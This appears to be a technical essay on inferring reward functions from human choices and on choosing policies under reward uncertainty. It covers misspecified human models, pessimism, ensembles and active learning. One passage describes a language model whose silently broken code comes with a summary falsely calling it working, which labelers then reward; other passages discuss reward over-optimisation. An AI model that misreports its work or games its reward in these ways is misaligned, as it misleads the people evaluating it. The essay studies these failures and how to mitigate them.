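Suppose the person with the desserts would be better off with fruit, by a reward gap of 1, but on Fridays temptation adds 3 in favour of cake. On Fridays they therefore choose cake with probability σ(2), or about 88%. A researcher who doesn't know about temptation fits a Boltzmann model with a single parameter g, cake's reward minus fruit's, whose true value is −1. The researcher's prior on g happens to be a Gaussian centred on this true value, with a variance of 1.

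| Fridays observed | Times the person chose cake | MAP estimate of g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −1 |
| 25 | 22 | 1.31 |
| 100 | 88 | 1.75 |
| 1,000 | 880 | 1.96 |

The prior was exactly right, but as data accumulated, the inference moved steadily away from it to the wrong answer. More data would have helped if the model of the chooser had been correct.

The researcher can add the temptation to the model as an unknown t, so that the probability of choosing cake is σ(g + t). Unlimited data then determine only the sum g + t, which is 2. This replaces the wrong answer with an ambiguity, which the priors resolve. If t has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the estimates are 0.5 for g and 1.5 for t, so the model still recommends cake. If the variance of t is 9, the estimates are −0.7 for g and 2.7 for t, so the model recommends fruit. The prior on the strength of temptation is a normative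 assumption, and here it matters more than the prior on the reward.

The model of the chooser in the dessert example was badly wrong, but small errors can also matter. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that someone could construct tiny biases in behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward function. The log-odds formula suggests how this can happen. If a bias moves the probability of a choice from 50% to 50.9%, the inferred reward gap changes by 0.04. The same 0.9-point shift from 99% to 99.9% changes the gap by 2.3, and a shift from 99.9% to 100% makes the gap infinite.

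Hong and colleagues also have a more encouraging result. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so a more accurate model guarantees a tighter bound on the reward error. It is worth checking that an application meets those assumptions before trusting its estimates.

Small errors do add up in Skalse and Abate's result about slightly wrong discount factors. Suppose a person discounts each step by 0.98 and the researcher assumes 0.99. For a goal 200 steps away, the person multiplies the reward by 0.98²⁰⁰, about 0.018, while the model multiplies it by 0.99²⁰⁰, about 0.134. To explain the same behaviour, the model's reward for the goal has to be 7.6 times too small.

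A model that assumes people are more rational than they are can produce reward functions that are dangerous as well as inaccurate. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* supposes that people refuse heroin at first but ask for more once they have had it. A system that assumes people know their own reward function has to find one that explains both answers, such as one in which heroin is good for anyone who received it before being asked. A robot that maximised this reward function would give people heroin before asking whether they wanted it. In a reply, Shah agrees that updating on all reward functions under the assumption that people are rational would be very strange and probably unsafe.

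Labelers can also be wrong about what they are looking at. Suppose a labeler compares two programs written by a language model. One fails with an error message, and the other fails silently but comes with a summary that describes it as working. If working code has a reward of 2 and broken code a reward of −1, a labeler who believes the summary sees a gap of 3 and prefers the silent failure 95% of the time. A reward model trained on the assumption that labelers see the truth will give silent failures the same reward as working code. A prior against rewarding broken code would only delay this error, as in the cake example.

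Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what the evaluator believed. If the model includes the labeler's belief that the second program works, the same comparison correctly shows that working code is better than broken code. Some ambiguity can remain even with a perfect model of beliefs, and they work out when it does. They also show that the model needn't be exact if it is flexible enough to cover the evaluator's true beliefs. They tentatively suggest taking such a model from the internal representations of large pretrained networks, but this assumes those representations capture what a person would believe, including mistakes.

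## Which policy should be chosen when several reward functions fit?

Estimating a reward function and choosing a policy are separate problems. In the accuracy-and-length example, unlimited comparisons determine only the sum of the two weights, which is 2. Someone with independent normal priors on the weights expects the long, inaccurate answer to score 2, with a standard deviation of 2.83. An answer that is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the typical one also scores 2, but with no uncertainty. Because the expected rewards are equal, choosing the certain answer over the uncertain one requires a rule beyond maximizing expected reward.

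### Acting on the average reward

Ramachandran and Amir proved that the average is enough if the goal is the highest expected value. For a fixed policy π, the total discounted reward from each state is (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, as in Ng and Russell's theorem. The matrix doesn't depend on the rewards, so averaging over the posterior gives

E[V_π(R)] = (I − γP_π)⁻¹·E[R].

A policy's expected value is therefore its value under the posterior mean reward, so the policy that is optimal for the mean reward has the highest expected value. It also has the smallest expected loss compared with the best policy for the true reward function, because the value of that best policy doesn't depend on which policy the robot follows. The result still holds with a KL penalty, since the penalty doesn't depend on the reward function.

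The proof assumes that the robot learns nothing more about the reward while it acts. Ramachandran and Amir also claim the result for other ways of combining the losses from different states, but their proof covers only the sum. If the goal is to minimize the largest loss in any state, another policy can do better.

The mean reward also depends on the prior. With the earlier prior, which gives more weight to reward functions where length matters less, the long answer's expected score falls from 2 to −0.4, and the policy that is optimal for the mean reward avoids that answer.

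### When the average picks the wrong action

Choi and Kim argue against the posterior mean using an example with five states in a row. One action, "right", moves the agent one state right with probability 0.6 and one state left with probability 0.4. The other, "reset", always moves it to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best action is "right" in every state.

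The observer sees the best action in every state, knows that the three middle states have zero reward, and has to infer the rewards at the two ends, which lie between 0 and 1. Choi and Kim use normal priors with variance 1, centred on the true values. Even so, the optimal policy for the posterior mean wrongly resets in the leftmost state. With a uniform prior, it resets in the two leftmost states. The MAP estimate leads to the right policy with both priors.

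The normal priors are less accurate than they sound because cutting them off at 0 and 1 shifts their means from the true values of 0.1 and 1 to about 0.47 and 0.54. Their peaks stay at the true values, which helps the MAP estimate but not the mean. With the uniform prior, the MAP estimate is the maximum-likelihood estimate, which sets the rewards to 0 and 1 because these values make the observed actions most probable.

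If the agent stays put when it can't move any further, "right" is better in the leftmost state only if the reward there is less than about 26% of the reward at the other end. The posterior mean exceeds this limit because the Boltzmann model gives some probability to reward functions under which the demonstrator was making mistakes. This couldn't happen if the demonstrator were known to be perfect. Ng and Russell's condition is linear in the rewards, so an average of reward functions that satisfy it also satisfies it.

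A simpler belief shows why the example doesn't contradict the theorem. Suppose only two reward functions remain: the true one, with a probability of 60%, and another that gives a reward of 1 at the left end and 0.5 at the right. The table gives the expected total reward from the leftmost state.

| Policy | If the rewards are 0.1 and 1 | If the rewards are 1 and 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right" in every state | 2.14 | 3.67 | 2.76 |
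| "Reset" in the leftmost state | 1.00 | 10.00 | 4.60 |

The theorem concerns the last column, where resetting is the better choice for someone who holds this belief. Choi and Kim's example concerns the first column, where resetting is a mistake. A single case can't refute a claim about averages, but this one shows that the policy with the highest expected value can be the wrong choice under the most probable reward function.

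The table also shows that the scale of the rewards matters. If we divide both rewards of the second candidate by 10, its optimal actions stay the same, but the average rewards become 0.1 and 0.62, so the best policy for the average now moves right. Rescaling can change the decision unless every candidate is multiplied by the same factor. When the data don't determine the scale, as with error-free choices, the prior determines it.

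Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates on their grids. With 36 weights and the true Gaussian prior, the policy for the posterior mean lost 2.21 and the policy for the MAP estimate lost 0.16. With 64 weights and a uniform prior, the posterior mean did better, with a loss of 0.35 against 1.63 for the MAP estimate. The theorem doesn't predict either result, because it requires the correct posterior. The expert in these tests made no Boltzmann errors, and the sampling method only approximates the mean.

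### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

A more cautious rule, called *pessimism*, judges each policy by a low estimate of its reward. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analysed it in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* for rewards of the form w·φ, where φ lists the known features of a response and w lists their weights.

Let x be the difference in features between the two responses in a pair, and let G be the average of xxᵀ over the n pairs in the data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. If ŵ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, then

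(w − ŵ)ᵀG(w − ŵ)

is, apart from the small addition, the average squared difference between the reward gaps that w and ŵ predict for the compared pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that for the true weights, this quantity is very probably below a limit f². With d features, f² shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n. In this sense maximum likelihood estimates the reward well, but only in the directions that the comparisons cover.

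The *confidence set* contains every w for which the quantity is at most f². The pessimistic rule chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable w in this set. If φ_π is the average of the features of the policy's responses and v is a fixed reference point, it maximises

ŵ·(φ_π − v) − f·√[(φ_π − v)ᵀG⁻¹(φ_π − v)].

The first term is the estimated reward relative to the reference point. The second is a penalty that grows when the policy differs from the reference point in ways the comparisons rarely tested.

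Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four options to show that ordinary maximum likelihood can fail. The options' features are (1, 1) for A, (1, 0) for B, (0, 0) for C and (0, 1) for D, and the true weights are −1 and 0.1. (A third feature, zero for every option, lets the weights add up to zero.) Labelers compare B with C once and A with B in every other comparison. C is better than B, but B has a 27% chance of winning their comparison. If B wins, the estimate of the first weight rises as far as the limit on the weights allows.

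The next table covers the case of 1,000 comparisons in which B wins against C and the other results match their true frequencies. Here f is 0.08, just enough for the confidence set to include the true weights, and C is the reference point.

| Option | True reward | Maximum-likelihood estimate | Penalty | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | 1.46 | 2.53 | −1.07 |
| B | −1.0 | 1.36 | 2.53 | −1.17 |
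| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Maximum likelihood chooses A, and the pessimistic rule chooses D, the best option. No comparison included D, but D differs from C only in the second feature, which 999 comparisons of A with B measured. Coverage therefore depends on which features the comparisons measure, not on whether a response appears in the data.

The average loss of maximum likelihood in this problem stays above 0.1 however large the number of comparisons, n, becomes. (The theorem states this for any n above 1, but the proof needs n to exceed 500.) The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In general, this guarantee holds if the expression under the square root stays bounded for the best policy, so the data need only cover the difference between the best policy and the reference point. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no other method can improve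 on this rate by more than a constant factor.

The reference point is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. This advice fails in their own counterexample, where B appears in every comparison. Measured from B, the pessimistic estimates are 0.02 for A, 0 for B, −3.89 for C and −3.79 for D, so the rule chooses A, which is almost the worst option. A cautious policy stays near its reference point, so it does badly when that point is a bad one.

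The formula applies to fixed features, so it can't be used directly when a neural network learns the reward. Zhu and colleagues regard penalties that keep the policy close to the original, such as the one in InstructGPT, as a practical substitute.

### A written reward function as evidence

Sometimes a person writes the reward function by hand, and the ambiguity comes from situations that the person didn't think of. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written function as evidence about what the designer wants instead of as its definition. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a function if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. For written weights w̃ and true weights w,

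P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β·w·φ̃),

where φ̃ lists the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the true weights. In one approximation, this amounts to pretending that the designer gave β demonstrations of that behaviour and applying inverse reinforcement learning to them.

In their test, a robot crosses a map to reach a target. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the designer writes a reward function for these terrains. The test map also has 5% lava. The weight on lava could not have affected the robot's behaviour in training, so the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior.

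Acting on the average reward may not help here. Suppose each step has a reward of −0.1, a shortcut across two squares of lava saves six steps, and the prior over a lava square's reward is uniform between −1 and 1. On average, the shortcut raises total reward by 0.6, so the robot takes it despite a 35% chance that it does more harm than good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample reward weights from the posterior and choose the route that is best under the worst sample. In the worst case, the shortcut lowers total reward by 1.4, so the robot goes around the lava.

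In their experiments, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward function literally. This remained true when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements of each square. All methods did worse when the designer based the reward on a classifier trained only on the training terrains, because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target.

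Two details of the planning method made a large difference. The first was taking the worst sample separately for each step, which worked better than taking one worst sample for the whole route because a single sample would have to assign a low reward to every dangerous terrain. The second was the reference point for rewards. For example, if every sampled reward function gives action 2 a reward of zero, the worst-case rule chooses action 2 unless action 1 is better under every sample. Measuring rewards relative to the average behaviour in training worked best, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

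### How much could a policy lose?

A researcher can also calculate how bad a policy might be without changing it. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) sample reward functions from the posterior, find the best policy for each, and record how much less reward the robot's policy earns. They sort these losses and report a high quantile, known in finance as the *value at risk*. To be 95% confident that the reported loss is above the true 95th percentile, a researcher with 1,000 independent samples would report the 961st smallest loss rather than the 950th, to allow for sampling error.

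Since doubling all rewards would double the loss, Brown and Niekum require the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1. They use a uniform prior over such weights and leave other priors to future work.

On 200 random grids, the bound was at least as large as the true loss 98% of the time. Its average error was 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. An older bound, which doesn't use the posterior, had average errors of 143 and 48. It would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to match the new method's result with one.

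A rule that considers every reward function can go wrong, as an example from a driving simulator shows. After a single demonstration of safe driving, Brown and Niekum compared three drivers: one that avoided other cars but preferred the right lane, one that ignored other cars, and one that tried to hit them. The absolute worst-case bound is calculated with whichever reward weights make the driver look worst, however improbable the demonstration makes them.

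| Driver | Collisions | Absolute worst-case loss | Loss at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

Ranking by the absolute worst case puts the safe driver last. The demonstrator changed lanes at random, so the safe driver differs most from the demonstration in its lane preference, and the worst-case reward function puts all its weight there. Ranking by the quantile accounts for the cars that the demonstrator avoided and puts the drivers in the correct order.

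The bound can fail if the model of the demonstrator is wrong. Brown and Niekum tested a demonstrator that took a random action 20% of the time. When they set the reliability coefficient β to 50, the bound was often below the true loss. Values between about 1 and 10 worked well, but someone with a real demonstrator would have to estimate the right range.

### Conservative ensembles

For language models, researchers often approximate the set of reward functions that fit the data by training several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

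Suppose the five models give one response scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and all give a second response a score of 1. The first response has the higher mean, 2 against 1. But its lowest score is −2, and its mean minus half the variance is 0, so both conservative rules prefer the second response.

In the experiments, a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. It labeled the training comparisons, and in some runs the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. When reward models with 44 million parameters each picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles raised the final score over single models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. The size of these percentages means little on its own, because it depends on where the reward scale puts its zero. With flipped labels, using the mean still led to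 over-optimisation, but using either of the two conservative rules didn't.

In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimisation required a coefficient 20 times as large and produced a clearly worse policy.

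The worst-case rule also needs a common reference point. Each model's scores include an arbitrary constant for every prompt. If one model happens to score all responses to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do, its score is always the lowest, and the ensemble behaves like a single model on that prompt.

Ensembles also need extra memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for a measure of uncertainty that needs less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives each reward function its own final layer on top of a shared language model, and uses the lowest score. But reward functions that share more of the network probably have more errors in common. Coste and colleagues' five models also started from the same pretrained network, and Eisenstein and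 colleagues found that models with different pretraining seeds disagree more.

### The price of caution

Ramachandran and Amir's theorem implies that, if the posterior is right, a pessimistic policy can't have a higher expected value than the policy that is optimal for the mean reward. In the opening example, avoiding the long answer doesn't lower the expected score, because the certain answer has the same expected score. If the long answer had an expected score of 3, avoiding it would lose 1 point on average. Someone who still chose the pessimistic policy would have to either care about more than the average or distrust the prior.

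It is often reasonable to distrust a prior, because it can depend on choices as arbitrary as the unit of length. Pessimism limits the damage when the prior was too favourable to a risky option. But it replaces the choice of prior with choices about the size of the confidence set, the quantile, the weight on the variance and the reference point.

A cautious robot also misses out on benefits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava. In the numerical example, if the unknown squares were each worth 1, the robot would earn 2.6 less reward by going round them.

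Pessimism protects only against the reward functions in the set. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior covers a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would give lava the correct reward, so even the worst case in the set could be too optimistic. An ensemble of reward models that all overrate lists has the same weakness.

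Making the set as large as possible doesn't solve this. In the driving simulator, improbable reward functions could make the safest policy look worst. If the set contains every reward function and its opposite, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the worst-case rule gives no basis for choosing a policy. A useful set must exclude some reward functions, so the worst-case rule requires a judgement about which ones are plausible, as averaging does.

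### Choosing what to ask

If the person can answer more questions, caution can be temporary. *Active learning* chooses the questions that best distinguish the reward functions that still fit. In the accuracy-and-length example, we would learn nothing new from another pair in which the better answer is also longer, but comparing the long, inaccurate answer with the typical one would separate the candidates. Someone who considers the weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) equally likely would be 88% sure of one of them after a single such comparison.

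Researchers can also use the penalty in the pessimistic rule to choose which comparisons to ask people to make. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the two responses whose difference in features, x, has the largest value of √(xᵀG⁻¹x). With 0.01 as the multiple of the identity matrix in G, this value is about 28 for the long answer and the typical one, and 1 for another pair of the kind already compared. Researchers who can collect more comparisons should look for differences with large values, although a policy should avoid them when it can't get more feedback.

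Uncertainty about the reward isn't always worth resolving. The weights (1, 1) and (0, 2) give the long answer different rewards, but both rank it above the typical one. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) therefore ask for a demonstration in the state where the current policy could lose the most, measured by the same kind of quantile as before. They stop when that loss falls below a chosen threshold.

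In one grid, every route from the rightmost squares crosses a blue square. A method that targets uncertain actions kept choosing those squares for its questions, although the answers couldn't help the robot avoid blue. The risk-based method chose a yellow square that the robot could avoid, and on random grids it reduced the policy's losses faster. When the person instead marked the good and bad parts of a route, an older method based on information gain yielded more information per question, but it took about 866 seconds to choose each question, compared with 0.01 seconds for the risk-based method.

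RLHF has used active learning from the start, with mixed results. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) note in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* that Christiano and colleagues asked for human feedback on the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most, and that this made performance worse in some tasks. Cercola and colleagues instead use a *Laplace approximation*, which treats the posterior as a normal distribution around the MAP estimate, with a large variance in directions where the loss is nearly flat. To limit computation, they apply it only to the last layer of the reward model, which has about 512 parameters in their language-model set-up.

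Their method picks a promising response and then a rival for it, giving equal weight to how strong the rival looks and how uncertain the result of the comparison is. Over five runs on a standard two-dimensional optimisation problem, its final error was on average 44% lower than an older Bayesian method's. In 38 further runs, weighting the two criteria equally needed fewer questions than using either alone. They also report gains in fine-tuning a language model with 70 million parameters. But a last-layer approximation can't represent uncertainty about the features that the rest of the network computes, so it may miss errors inherited from pretraining.

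Other recent work improves the theory or the computation. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines randomised exploration with a statistical design for choosing comparisons, and updates less often to reduce the work for labelers. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves that one of its methods needs close to the smallest possible number of labels when reward gaps are bounded. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tracks uncertainty in a small subspace of a neural network's weights. On simulated control tasks, it learned at least as much per question as four common Bayesian methods, but the resulting policies were only about as good as theirs.

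A better reward model does not necessarily produce a better policy, which is a reason to choose comparisons by their effect on the policy. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) does this, as Brown and colleagues did for demonstrations. A review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), cautions that many design methods treat the reward model as approximately linear near the current estimate, and that nobody has fully studied how good this approximation is for deep networks. It also describes methods that choose both the question and the labeler.

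### What new questions can't settle

Some ambiguities remain no matter what the researcher asks. The constant for each prompt stays unknown, but it doesn't affect which response is best. The scale of the rewards also stays unknown if nobody knows how reliable the person's choices are. This can change the decision when a policy averages over several reward functions, as in the five-state example.

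The ambiguity between a planner and a reward function is more serious. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer knows the person's entire policy, including their answer to every possible question. Even then, a person who wants fruit and answers truthfully would give the same answers as a person who wants cake and always reports the opposite of what they want. The observer can tell them apart only by making an assumption about how people's answers relate to what they want.

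Asking the labeler more questions also can't correct an error that the labeler makes too. If a labeler believes a false summary of a broken program, asking again will produce the same preference, and the reward model will assign it a higher probability. The labeler needs better information, such as the result of running the program.

Selecting response pairs on which the reward functions disagree also misses any mistake they all share. If five reward models all overrate lists, they will agree on pairs that test this, so the method will rate those pairs as uninformative. Labelers will have a chance to reject the lists if they are also shown some randomly chosen pairs of the policy's latest responses.
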